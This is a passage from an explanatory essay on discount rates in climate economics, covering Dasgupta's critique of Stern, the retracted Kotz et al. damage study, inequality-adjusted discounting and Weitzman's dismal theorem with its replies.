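A study by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig uses changes in global rather than local temperature and finds much larger damage. Energy Monitor reports that the study puts the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide above $1,000, compared with $151 when the same method uses local temperature. Global temperature may capture extreme wind and rain that local averages miss. Kopits and colleagues left the study out because a single worldwide series makes it harder to separate the effect of warming from other things that changed over the same years.

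*The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024, projected strong income losses in most regions and was widely used as a source for large damage, but it is no longer reliable. After other scientists criticised it, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz revised the paper in August 2025 and retracted it on 3 December 2025. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* considered the revisions too extensive for a correction, and the three planned to submit a new version for peer review. The revised figures showed a smaller effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

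The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had just used the retracted study to update its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. An analyst who uses a consumption forecast from those scenarios to justify a low discount rate is relying on the retracted estimates.

### What property and bond prices can show

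Prices of very long-lived assets offer a check on these models because they reflect how investors value the distant future. The best-known evidence comes from places where people can buy a house either outright or on a 100-year lease. The difference between the two prices is what buyers will pay for the use of the house after year 100. Newell and colleagues cite work by Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel, who found from such prices that investors discount property income 100 years away at less than 2.6% a year.

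The method works because this price difference is very sensitive to the discount rate. Suppose rents grow by 0.7% a year. The years after the first century then account for 15% of the price of owning the house outright at a discount rate of 2.6%, but only 1.4% at a rate of 5%, which would be hard to notice.

The result is good evidence against using rates of 4% or 5% for property income a century away, but much weaker evidence about later centuries. At the estimated rates, half of the value of income after year 100 comes from the next 36 years, so prices would hardly change if investors used a quite different rate for year 300. The estimate also depends on what buyers expect rents to do, which can't be inferred from the price alone.

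Property isn't a safe asset either. Rents tend to be higher when people are richer, so property income probably has a positive β, and Newell and colleagues point out that 2.6% may overstate the risk-free rate. The right rate is lower still for a loss that is larger in poorer futures, but we can't tell how much lower from lease prices alone.

The discount rate on a climate loss that is worse in poorer futures could be negative even if the rate on property is positive. A house bought outright can earn rent forever. If investors discounted distant rents at less than the rate at which they expected rents to grow, the house's price would have no upper limit. Houses sell for finite prices, so the long-run rate on rents must be higher than expected rent growth, and therefore positive unless investors expect rents to fall. This argument applies only to payments that vary with income as rents do.

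Bond prices give more direct evidence about the risk-free rate, but only for a few decades ahead. Yields on ten-year American government bonds, after inflation, were close to zero for much of 2010–20 and negative for long periods. To estimate rates for the 2200s, economists fit a statistical model to past interest rates and extend it forward. Newell and colleagues use six such models and prefer one by Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch, because it draws on recent rates and on the same period as their growth forecasts, 1900–2017.

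These models can't test whether the long-run rate is negative, because their design mostly rules it out. Four of the six use the logarithm of the interest rate, so the rate can never fall below zero. Bauer and Rudebusch's model allows negative rates, and some simulated rates drift far below zero, but Newell and colleagues reset any negative average to zero, arguing that few economists expect negative rates to last for long.

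That choice also affects their estimate of η. They reject η = 2 partly because it would make the risk-free rate fall faster than the interest-rate models suggest. If they had let the average rate go negative, the fitted η would probably have been somewhat higher.

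## Choosing the ethical parameters and whose consumption to count

Newell and colleagues fit η to interest rates, treating it as a fact about how people save. Dasgupta treats δ and η as ethical judgements, and thinks evaluators should test values for them by working out what those values would require of people in simple imaginary economies.

Of the three economists Dasgupta's citizen reads (Cline, Nordhaus and Stern), only Nordhaus chose a δ well above zero. Cline's δ is zero and his η is 1.5, so at growth of 1.3% a year his rate should be 1.95%, slightly below the 2.05% that Dasgupta reports. A δ of 0.1% would give 2.05%. Cline's rate is higher than Stern's at that growth rate but lower when consumption falls, because Cline's η is higher.

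Dasgupta can't see how to justify a δ much above zero when the future is certain. At 2%, a common value in economics, the well-being of people 35 years from now counts half as much as ours, only because they live later. The chance of extinction is a separate reason for a positive δ. The main argument against Dasgupta's view is a theorem by Tjalling Koopmans about ranking infinite futures. If the ranking is continuous, and if making one generation better off and none worse off always counts as an improvement, the ranking must favour earlier generations to some extent. Dasgupta replies that the theorem doesn't determine how much, so δ can be as close to zero as anyone likes.

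Dasgupta also criticises Cline and Stern for taking η from studies of consumer behaviour and δ from moral philosophers. Nordhaus at least used the same kind of evidence for both. But Dasgupta doesn't want ethicists to dictate the answer, and says that if his citizen still disagrees with him about δ, evaluators should try her values too.

### Testing η by how much people should save

With δ near zero, η alone determines how consumption is shared between generations. Dasgupta first tests values of η on two people alive today, one consuming $360 a year and the other $36,000. With η = 1, a 1% cut is equally bad for both. With η = 2, taking 1% from the poor person is as bad as taking 50% from the rich one, and with η = 3 it is as bad as taking 93%. He doesn't trust this test, because our reactions to such large transfers also reflect worries about incentives. He instead asks how much a generation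 should save for its descendants.

In his model, the discount rate on the best path equals the return on investment, r, so consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate. Output is r times wealth, so saving a share s of output makes wealth grow at s × r. The best share to save is therefore

s = (r − δ) / (ηr).

With a return of 4% and Stern's parameters, people should save about 97% of their output and live on $2.50 of every $100 they produce. Their consumption would then grow by 3.9% a year and take about 95 years to reach the $100 they could have had every year by saving nothing. Dasgupta calls this absurd and concludes that η = 1 shows too little aversion to inequality. He prefers values of 2 to 3, and perhaps higher.

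| Parameters | δ | η | Rate at 1.3% growth | Rate at −1% growth | Share of output to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | −1.5% | 67% |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | 2.0% | 25% |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | −0.9% | 97% |
| Stern's δ with η = 2 | 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | −1.9% | 49% |
| Stern's δ with η = 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 4.0% | −2.9% | 32% |

With η = 3 and steady growth, Dasgupta would discount climate losses almost as steeply as Nordhaus. They disagree sharply only if consumption might fall.

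Nordhaus's parameters pass the saving test because they imply a saving rate of 25%, which is ordinary. Setting δ = 0.1% and η = 3.9 gives the same rate, and consumption on the best path grows by 1% a year in both cases, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two pairs. But if the economy shrinks by 1% a year, a dollar a century from now is worth 14 cents today with Nordhaus's pair and about $45 with the other.

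Brad DeLong, an economist, objected on his blog in November 2006 that Stern's parameters don't require such extreme saving if technology improves by itself. In that case, he calculated, people would consume 77.5% of output, which is "far from absurd". Arnold Kling's post on Econlib illustrates this with an island whose fruit trees yield 3% more each year without any replanting. Dasgupta's formula gives the same answer as DeLong's calculation. Consumption should grow by 3.9% a year, but technology supplies 3 points of that, so saving has to supply only 0.9 points, which takes a saving rate of 0.9/4, or 22.5%. Kling doubts that anyone could defend assuming that technology improves by itself as fast as 3% a year. If the rate were 1.3%, people should still save 65% of output.

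Dasgupta argues that all productivity growth already results from investment, because his definition of wealth includes knowledge and skills. He adds that if his model also included progress that required no investment, consumption could grow faster than any constant rate, which no economy has managed for long.

DeLong made a stronger point when he noted that output in the model is much broader than GDP. In the first version of his argument, which Taylor quotes, Dasgupta compared the 97.5% with Britain's saving of about 15% of GDP, and those two figures don't measure the same thing. A fairer comparison uses the model's definition of output for both. If the return is 4% and consumption grows by 1.3% a year, people must already be saving about a third of that output. Under Stern's parameters, they should cut their consumption from about $67 to $2.50 out of every $100. The objection to η = 1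 therefore still holds, unless much of the growth we see comes without saving.

The same arithmetic shows that η = 3 looks so reasonable because it recommends saving 32%, which is what people in such an economy already save. Choosing parameters because they recommend roughly what people already do comes close to inferring η from their behaviour, which is the method Dasgupta criticises in Nordhaus.

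Stern complained that the 97% comes from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agrees, but replies that nobody can see which parameter produces the result in a large computer model. According to Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Dasgupta thinks the implied saving rates are too high ethically, while Weitzman thinks they are too high as a description of how people behave. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, later blamed errors in the discounting debate partly on economists' neglect of how large the damage from climate change could be. If he is right, the growth forecast is also in doubt, and a high η could then favour more action on climate change.

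### What experts choose

In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the questions from an earlier survey of economists to philosophers who had published on discounting. Of the 46 they approached, 29 replied, but many disliked reducing the matter to numbers and only ten gave a value for η.

The philosophers' median δ was 0.075% and their median η was 1.25, compared with 0.5% and 1 for the economists. Only the difference in δ is statistically significant. The philosophers' lower δ and higher η roughly cancel out, so when Nesje and colleagues put the two pairs of medians into an updated version of DICE, they got almost the same cost for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists.

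The philosophers' lower median δ and higher median η nearly cancel only because consumption grows. At 1.3% growth, the medians imply discount rates of 1.7% for the philosophers and 1.8% for the economists. If consumption falls by 1% a year, the rates are about −1.2% and −0.5%, and a dollar in 100 years is worth $3.24 today at the philosophers' rate and $1.65 at the economists'. Three of the ten philosophers who gave both parameters chose δ = 0 and η = 2, the values in Dasgupta's first example. One respondent thought that climate change might push growth as low as −2%.

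*Discounting Disentangled* (2018) surveyed more than 200 expert economists, about three-quarters of whom were comfortable with a long-run discount rate of 2%. But most of the experts did not recommend the rate that their own δ, η and growth forecast would give under the Ramsey rule. Some wanted to allow for uncertainty, inequality or the loss of things money can't replace. Their support for 2% is therefore poor evidence of what rate they would choose for a shrinking economy.

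### One number for three judgements

Dasgupta complains that once δ is zero, η has to do "an awful lot of work", because it measures how much we mind inequality between generations, inequality among people alive at the same time, and risk. Evidence about one of these may not carry over to the others. Robert Hall's study of how American consumers spread their spending over time gave values of roughly 2 to 4. Stern himself had inferred a value of 2 in 1976 from British income tax rates, which reflect how a country shares income among its own citizens. The small amounts that rich countries spend on foreign aid suggest a much lower value.

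Dasgupta also suggests trying utility functions in which η rises as people get richer. In a shrinking economy η would then fall along with consumption, so the discount rate would be less negative for people who had become very poor.

To see what happens when the evaluator uses one number for inequality and another for risk, let η measure only aversion to inequality between dates, and let γ (gamma) measure aversion to risk. Take the earlier example in which consumption is 100 today and in 100 years will be 400 with probability 0.9 or 50 with probability 0.1. The evaluator first uses γ to find the sure level of consumption that would be as good as this gamble. With consumption c measured as a multiple of today's, that level is

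m = (E[c^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

The evaluator then uses η to compare m with today's consumption. With δ = 0, a sure unit in 100 years is worth m^(γ−η) × E[c^(−γ)] today. If γ and η are equal, the first factor equals 1, which leaves the formula from the earlier sections.

| Inequality aversion η | Risk aversion γ | Sure level as good as the gamble | Value today of a sure $1 | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
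| 2 | 2 | 235 | $0.46 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 89 | $2.25 | −0.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 235 | $0.04 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 89 | $3.20 | −1.2% |

Raising γ from 2 to 5 turns the rate negative even though the possible futures and η are unchanged. An evaluator with γ = 5 gives the bad outcome so much weight that the gamble is worth less to them than today's certain 100. Raising η alone increases the rate, because with γ = 2 the future still looks better than the present, so a stronger dislike of inequality favours people today. Once the gamble looks worse than the present, a higher η lowers the rate.

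Yearly shocks to growth work in a similar way. With η = 2 and expected growth of 1.5%, the rate turns negative at a volatility of 6.3% if γ = 5, but at 4.5% if γ = 10. Models that try to explain asset prices often use an η of about two-thirds and a γ of about 9, which put the threshold at 3.7%, not far above the recorded volatility of 3%. If the decline is certain, γ makes no difference and the rate is still δ + ηg.

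There is a serious argument for using one number for both risk aversion and inequality aversion. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging a society by what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. To that person, belonging to a poor generation is just a bad draw, so aversion to inequality has to equal aversion to risk. An evaluator who accepts this can't combine a risk aversion of γ = 5 with an inequality aversion of η = 2. An evaluator who thinks justice between generations is more than a fair lottery can use both values, but should then defend γ on ethical grounds rather than take it from financial markets.

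### Rich and poor in the same future

The discount rate also depends on who pays and who benefits. Greaves points out that the standard framework ignores differences in consumption between people alive at the same time, a simplification she calls "far from innocuous".

Suppose society has two groups of equal size, and the rich consume five times as much as the poor. Over the next 100 years, consumption grows by 1.5% a year for the rich and stays the same for the poor, so average consumption grows by 1.4% a year. With δ = 0 and η = 2, an analyst who looks only at the average gets a discount rate of 2.7%, which makes a dollar in 100 years worth 7 cents today. The table shows what that dollar is worth when the analyst also considers who pays today to prevent a loss and who would otherwise bear it.

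| Who pays today | Who would bear the loss | Value today of $1 in 100 years | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | $0.05 | 3.0% |
| Poor | Poor | $1.00 | 0 |
| Rich | Poor | $25 | −3.2% |
| Poor | Rich | $0.002 | 6.2% |
| Everyone, equal amounts | Everyone, equal amounts | $0.96 | 0.04% |
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | Everyone, in proportion to consumption | $0.22 | 1.5% |

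When everyone pays and loses equal amounts, the discount rate is almost zero, because almost all the harm from the loss falls on the poor. It isn't negative, because the poor are no worse off than before. If their consumption instead fell by 0.5% a year, the rate would be about −1%, even though the average person would be getting much richer.

The −3.2% rate for payments from rich to poor is instead negative because of today's gap between the two groups, which makes a dollar worth 25 times as much to a poor person as to a rich person at any date. Spread over 100 years, a factor of 25 is equivalent to −3.2% a year, but over 500 years it is only −0.6%.

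Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, generalize this reasoning. They define a separate discount rate for each combination of payer, beneficiary and possible future, based on how much good a unit of consumption would do each of the two people. A project's discount rate is a kind of average of these rates. For very distant benefits, the average depends only on the lowest of them, just as Weitzman's averaged discount factors eventually depend on the lowest rate.

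If a project pays off most in the possible future where the poorest people are poorest, its long-run discount rate is the rate between the worst-off people who pay for it today and the worst-off people in that future, regardless of the exact probabilities and shares. An earlier paper, *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2012), illustrates the effect of inequality with RICE-2010, a version of DICE that divides the world into regions. In the long run, the rate comes close to what it would be if only poor people paid and benefited.

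The proof assumes that everybody alive at the later date gets at least a minimum share of the benefit, so it would not cover a sea wall that protected only rich people's houses. It also assumes that the worst future keeps some fixed probability, however small. The approach to the limit can be very slow. Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that, with a billion or more people sharing the benefit, the error may not fall below one percentage point for 3,000 years.

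They also give an example in which the discount rate approaches its long-run value faster. It has a rich and a poor group like those above, with δ = 0 and η = 2. There is a 90% chance that consumption grows by 1.5% a year for the rich and 1.3% for the poor, and a 10% chance that it stays constant for both. The rate for a sure benefit is 2.1% at 50 years, 1.8% at 100, 1.1% at 200 and 0.4% at 500. For a benefit that arrives only if consumption stagnates, the rate is zero at every horizon.

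So the result makes the rate negative only if, in some possible future, the poorest people are poorer than the poorest people who pay today. In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, Fleurbaey and Zuber think climate policy may meet this condition, because growth and climate damage are uncertain and the poorest populations may be the most vulnerable to warming. The positive β from DICE doesn't refute their view, since DICE has only one average person for the whole world, but it doesn't support it either. They need evidence about how poor the poorest could become.

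The negative rate also depends on judging each future by the sum of people's utilities. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a world in which consumption will either grow at rate g forever or shrink at rate g forever. Summing utilities gives a long-run discount rate for a sure benefit that approaches −ηg. A rule that also gives priority to the worst off among everyone who ever lives in each future produces a positive rate if g is large.

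The sign changes because, in the shrinking future, people 100 years from now are no longer the worst off, since everyone after them is poorer still. In the growing future, they are worse off than all their descendants, so the rule gives them more weight there. The result holds only if humanity survives for more than twice as long as the horizon in question. A strong concern for the worst off can therefore lead either towards or away from a negative rate.

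### Why not help today's poor first?

If rich people should make sacrifices for poor people in the future, they should presumably also make them for poor people now. In the two-group example, a dollar for the poor person is worth as much as $25 for the rich payer, whether the poor person receives it today or in 100 years.

According to Dasgupta, the economist Thomas Schelling objected in 1999 that rich countries' moral talk about climate change is inconsistent with how little they give in foreign aid. Schelling thought it fairer and more efficient to invest in machines, health and education now, especially in poor countries, and to spend on climate change later, when people are richer.

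Dasgupta puts average consumption in the rich world at about 20 times that in the poor world. A dollar then does 20 times as much good in the poor world if η = 1, 400 times as much if η = 2, and 8,000 times as much if η = 3. Governments that believed in η = 3 would give far more aid than they do.

Dasgupta replies that we have a special responsibility for harm we cause. If future generations inherit a badly damaged Earth, that will be partly our doing, and people in rich countries will have contributed more. Today's extreme poverty has other causes besides colonialism and unfair trade, including bad government and conflict within poor countries. Outsiders can do little about these without violating those countries' autonomy. He adds that rich people in western democracies already pay far more than 2% of their incomes to help their fellow citizens, and he admits that his argument isn't airtight.

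His reply is a good reason to cut emissions, but a weak defence of a negative discount rate. Our responsibility not to harm people, for example by flooding their homes, doesn't depend on whether they are poor. One of the philosophers who answered Nesje and colleagues took this view and recommended η = 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. With η = 0 and δ = 0, the rate is zero whether people get richer or poorer. The reply also doesn't support a negative rate for losses that we wouldn't cause, such as a future earthquake or a natural pandemic.

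A better answer to Schelling exists exactly when the discount rate between today's poor and tomorrow's poor is negative. He expected tomorrow's poor to be richer than today's. If their consumption instead falls by 0.5% a year for a century, a dollar will do them 2.7 times as much good as it would do poor people now, and dollar for dollar they should come first. But aid to people alive today may also make their descendants richer. If poor families could invest a dollar at 2% a year, it would be worth $7.39 to their descendants in 100 years, so a dollar spent on preventing a future loss would have to save those descendants more than $7.39 to be the better choice.

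## When uncertainty is so large that no discount rate exists

In the model with random returns, the share of output that society should save rises steeply with volatility, reaching 100% when volatility is a little above 16% a year. Nobody would then ever consume anything, which can't be the best plan, so Dasgupta concludes that no best plan exists (his Proposition 4).

Dasgupta thinks nobody should believe a model that puts explicit probabilities on events 100 to 200 years away. He cites econometric work showing that if forecasters must estimate the mean and volatility of returns from a limited record, they can't treat a very long run of bad returns as improbable. His own model assumes that both numbers are known, so he uses a large σ to allow for ignorance.

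### Where the threshold lies

The proof starts from the earlier condition for the best plan:

s^(−η) × E[R^(1−η)] / (1+δ) = 1.

As before, s is the share of wealth that society keeps and R is one plus the return. The rule for bell curves gives the average in the middle as (1+r̄)^(−(η−1)) × e^(½η(η−1)σ²). Solving for s and taking logarithms,

ln s = ½(η−1)σ² − ((η−1)/η) ln(1+r̄) − (1/η) ln(1+δ).

Only the first term depends on volatility, and if η is above 1 it grows without limit. The share s reaches 1 when

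½σ² = ln(1+r̄)/η + ln(1+δ)/(η(η−1)).

With an expected return of 4% and δ = 0.1%, the threshold volatility is 20.1% for η = 2 and 16.3% for η = 3, which Dasgupta rounds to 17%. He says the threshold volatility for η = 3 is "a bit over 7" times the average log return, but his rounded figures, 0.17 and 0.027, give 6.3.

| η | Risk-free rate is negative above a volatility of | No best plan above a volatility of | Risk-free rate at the second threshold |
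|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0% | 20.1% | −4.1% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% | −4.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 14.1% | −4.0% |

Between the two thresholds, the model has both a best plan and a negative risk-free rate, so a negative rate doesn't by itself mean that no best plan exists. The thresholds differ for every η above 1. The risk-free rate is ln(1+r̄) − ησ², which reaches zero when σ² = ln(1+r̄)/η. If δ = 0, the best plan disappears at exactly twice that variance, so the risk-free rate on a best plan can fall no lower than about minus the expected return. In that case, an analyst who gets −8% for a sure loss from this model, with returns averaging 4%, has used a variance too high for a best plan to exist.

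A society that saves too little reaches infinitely bad expected total well-being at a much lower volatility. For a society that saves a quarter of its output, this happens at a volatility of about 8.3%, although a better plan is still available.

### What breaks down

Dasgupta says that above the threshold a higher saving rate always gives higher expected well-being, but also, "to put it crudely", that every saving policy gives an infinitely awful outcome. Only the second description is accurate. With η = 3, utility is −1/(2C²), which is negative and becomes enormous in size when consumption C is tiny. Above the threshold, its expected size grows faster each year than discounting at δ shrinks it, whatever society saves. The sum over all years is therefore minus infinity for every plan, so it can't be used to rank them.

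Dasgupta concludes that discount rates are then undefined too. He defines the rate by a swap that leaves total well-being unchanged, and no swap can change a total of minus infinity. But a swap affects only two terms of the sum, so an evaluator can compare those two and ignore the rest.

Suppose society saves a quarter of its output, volatility is 10%, δ = 0.1% and η = 3. Total well-being is minus infinity, yet the risk-free rate is −2.9% a year, so a sure dollar in 100 years is worth about $18 today. I therefore think the breakdown is narrower than Dasgupta says. We can't choose a best plan or calculate any discount rate that depends on one, but we can still calculate a rate from a forecast. The $18 is open to question, because most of it comes from futures in which consumption falls to about 8% of today's level, and the chance of it falling that low is about one in 740.

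### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that a discount rate can fail to exist even over a finite horizon. His model has two dates, the present and about two centuries from now. The logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but the evaluator doesn't know its standard deviation and has to estimate it from n observations, together with prior beliefs that carry as much weight as another k observations.

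Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fat tails. The probability density for a fall of x in log consumption shrinks only like x^(−(n+k)), while the value of an extra unit to people whose consumption has fallen that far grows like e^(ηx). Because the exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, the average value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption is infinite, however many observations the evaluator has.

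In Dasgupta's model, expected harm is finite in any single year, but its sum over an endless future diverges, even with thin tails. In Weitzman's model, the value of one sure unit of consumption at a single date is already infinite. Ending the evaluation at year 500 would therefore avoid the problem in Dasgupta's model but not in Weitzman's.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how much the evaluator knows. When the estimated spread is small, the exponential starts to dominate once log consumption has fallen by about (n+k)/η. With η = 2 and knowledge worth 100 observations, that is a fall of 50, which would leave the whole world's yearly consumption worth much less than a cent. With knowledge worth only 10 observations, it is a fall of 5, which leaves people with about 0.7% of what they have today. That would be an almost unimaginable catastrophe, but it is still a meaningful level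 of consumption.

Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below a floor. He ties the floor to the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. If λ is this value as a multiple of yearly consumption, the floor is

D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100, which is in line with studies of the value of individual lives. It is 0.1% if λ is 1,000, which might be nearer the value of civilisation per person. Under the theorem, the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ rises.

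Weitzman calculates that with λ = 1,000, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With λ = 100, the same formula gives 33%. He admits that any estimate of λ is very rough, and says this is his point. Replacing infinity with a finite number doesn't help much if that number depends on a floor that nobody knows how to set.

He averaged 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and added a rough allowance for warming that releases more carbon from soils and the sea floor. He got about a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they now look too high, at least for the part due to climate sensitivity. The middle study of his 22 gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 6.4°C, whereas the Intergovernmental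 Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C in 2021.

### The replies

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) repeated that where those conditions hold, society's expected loss is indefinitely large and cost-benefit analysis can't be used.

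He criticized, among other things, the utility function with a constant η, which gives extreme results when consumption is close to zero. With η = 2, for example, a society would give up half its consumption to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of falling to a billionth of today's level. Few people would accept that trade, even if they accept η = 2 for ordinary differences in income.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that Nordhaus uses the same function in all his models, so if it can't be trusted for catastrophes, neither can the finding that catastrophes hardly matter. He also argued that economists chose DICE's damage formula for mild warming, but the model extends it to extreme warming. Other formulas that fit mild warming equally well can justify much deeper cuts in emissions.

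Nordhaus also objected to averaging the 22 studies because he regarded them as repeated measurements of one distribution. Weitzman thought most climate scientists would see them as different models. Weitzman was willing to suppose that the chance of more than 10°C was 2% instead of 5%, but he thought that was still bad enough.

Robert Pindyck, who wrote in the same 2011 symposium as Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus, argued against the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption can grow without limit. If that value has an upper limit, its average is finite however fat the tails are. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one with the same standard deviation, because the fat-tailed one has more probability at extreme outcomes but less at moderately bad ones. The chance of a result at least 1.5 standard deviations below average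 is 6.7% for a bell curve and 4.0% for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. If the limit takes effect before the far tail, the bell curve can imply larger expected losses.

In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he had used to express them. Read that way, he and Pindyck are closer than they seem, since Pindyck also has to choose a limit and his answer also depends on it.

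Arrow (2009), in *A note on uncertainty and discounting in models of economic growth*, which followed many discussions with Dasgupta, cites Karl Menger's 1934 article on the St Petersburg game, in which a coin decides when play ends and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite. Menger showed that valuing the prize by its utility doesn't solve the problem in general, because if utility has no upper limit, someone can always design prizes that rise fast enough to make expected utility infinite. The dismal theorem describes the same problem with losses in place of prizes, which suggests the same solution, a limit on utility.

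Another problem for Weitzman's argument is that climate change isn't the only possible catastrophe. If a fat tail makes the case for preventing one disaster infinitely strong, it does the same for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and society can't spend everything on each of them. Weitzman answers that we know more about some of these risks than others. Astronomers can closely estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike because they have records of past impacts and can track orbits. He estimates that a climate cataclysm is roughly 10,000 times as likely as such a strike over two centuries, though his own figures give about 5,000. His reply is sensible, but it relies on ranking the dangers by probability, which the theorem was supposed to make secondary.

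### Four ways out

Dasgupta considers four ways of restoring a best plan and finds none entirely satisfactory. At the start, he also rejects choosing an η close enough to 1. At a volatility of 30%, η would have to be below about 1.1, and he has already argued that such values show too little concern for inequality.

An analyst can cut off the tail of the distribution by assuming that returns never fall below some level. Integrated assessment models do this implicitly, because they consider a finite number of scenarios. Dasgupta objects that there is "no ready recipe" for where to cut. For example, if volatility is 20% and η = 3, which is beyond the threshold, ruling out any year that destroys more than about 30% of wealth is just enough to restore a best plan, but there is still none if a year can destroy a third. No evidence about economies is precise enough to tell those two assumptions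 apart.

The second option is a **bounded utility function**, in which even the worst poverty lowers utility by only a finite amount. This requires η to be below 1 for very poor people. Dasgupta cites Arrow's 1965 observation that in the simplest function with limits at both ends, η rises with consumption and passes 1. In *Policymaking for posterity*, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser likewise hold that even human extinction doesn't merit infinite negative utility.

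Bounding utility implies an odd attitude to extreme poverty. If η is ½ among the very poor, losing 1% of consumption is twice as bad for someone on $360 a year as for someone on $90. Bounded utility also doesn't escape the dismal theorem. Weitzman's proof requires only that η stay above zero as consumption approaches zero, so the value of a *marginal* unit is still infinite, although the total loss from a catastrophe is finite. Pindyck's proposal goes further by limiting the marginal value itself.

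With a finite horizon, the calculation stops at some date, so the sum can't diverge. Dasgupta says the date would be arbitrary, and he is right about the saving plan, which depends heavily on the date chosen. With volatility at 20% and η = 3, today's people should consume $12 of every $100 they produce if the horizon is 100 years, $2.54 if 200 years, and 4 cents if 500 years.

The discount rate, however, doesn't depend on the end date. In every year before the end, society must still be indifferent about investing one more unit, so the condition that fixed the risk-free rate still holds. The rate is −8.1% for all three horizons, and it comes mainly from futures in which consumption falls by almost 9% a year.

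**A rising hazard rate.** Dasgupta's δ can stand for the yearly chance that humanity dies out, and a high enough δ makes the sum converge. In the same example, a constant hazard would have to be 4.2% a year, which implies that humanity survives about 24 years on average. A hazard that starts at 0.1% and grows by 2% a year would reach that level after about 190 years. For the sum to converge at any volatility, however large, the hazard would have to rise without limit. Dasgupta says we have little idea how to model this in a scientifically reasonable way. The assumption is at least a claim about the world that evidence could count against. Like the finite horizon, it leaves the risk-free rate unchanged on the best plan, because δ drops out of the formula.

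Modellers tend to combine these devices. *Expected Utility and Catastrophic Risk in a Stochastic Economy-Climate Model*, for instance, examines how to keep expected utility usable when a climate model includes catastrophes, which makes the choice of utility function part of the modelling.

### What an analyst can still report

An analyst can first test whether the cut-off matters. The table applies a consumption floor to the earlier example with an uncertain growth trend and η = 2, and gives the value today of a sure dollar received at each of three dates.

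| Lowest possible consumption (share of today's) | In 100 years | In 200 years | In 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.43 | $1.19 | $2.08 |
| 1% | $0.44 | $4.77 | $27 |
| 0.1% | $0.44 | $8.84 | $223 |
| No floor | $0.44 | $10.59 | about $13,900 |

At 100 years the floor makes almost no difference, so the analyst can report a single rate. At 200 years the rate is negative with any of these floors, but it ranges from −0.1% to −1.2%, so the analyst can be more confident in its sign than in its value. At 300 years the rate depends mostly on which floor is chosen. The problem arises here even though the tails are thin, so assuming a normal distribution doesn't remove it.

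Even when the full average is infinite or unknown, an analyst can often find a minimum value for it. Every possible future adds a positive amount to the value of a sure unit, so leaving some out can only make the total too low. Suppose an analyst is confident only that people in 100 years have at least a 5% chance of consuming a fifth of what we do. With η = 2, an extra unit would then do 25 times as much good as it does today, so this future alone adds 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 to the value of a sure unit. The discount rate for a sure loss is therefore at most −0.2%, whatever happens in the other 95% of cases.

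The same sum gives a break-even probability of 4% in this example. Anyone who puts the chance of that future above 4% should accept a negative rate, and this doesn't require agreement about the far tail. If the loss varies across futures, the analyst multiplies each future's contribution by the size of the loss in that future.

Calculating the present value of losses that go on forever requires an end date, even when a best plan exists. At a negative discount rate, a sure loss of $1 a year forever has an infinite present value. Reporting the value up to year 100, year 200 and so on avoids an infinite total and shows how much of the value comes from the distant future.

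Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, doubt that better data will soon solve this problem. Estimates of climate sensitivity disagree most about the worst cases, and when they wrote, the uncertainty had barely narrowed in decades. They suggest that expected utility may be of limited use for climate policy and review decision rules that don't require a single agreed set of probabilities. One well-known such rule judges each policy by its expected result under the least favourable distribution that experts consider credible. This avoids averaging over distributions that nobody knows how to weight, but someone still has to decide which distributions are credible, and if one of them is fat-tailed, the infinity returns.

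## Valuing collapse and extinction

Even a finite loss can be too large for a discount rate to value correctly, because using the rate means valuing every unit lost the same as the first. In the two-state example, people consume 100 units today but only 50 in the poor future, which has a 10% chance. In that future, a unit is worth four of today's units when people have 50. If a disaster cuts them to 40, the next unit lost is worth 6.25, and at 10 it is worth 100.

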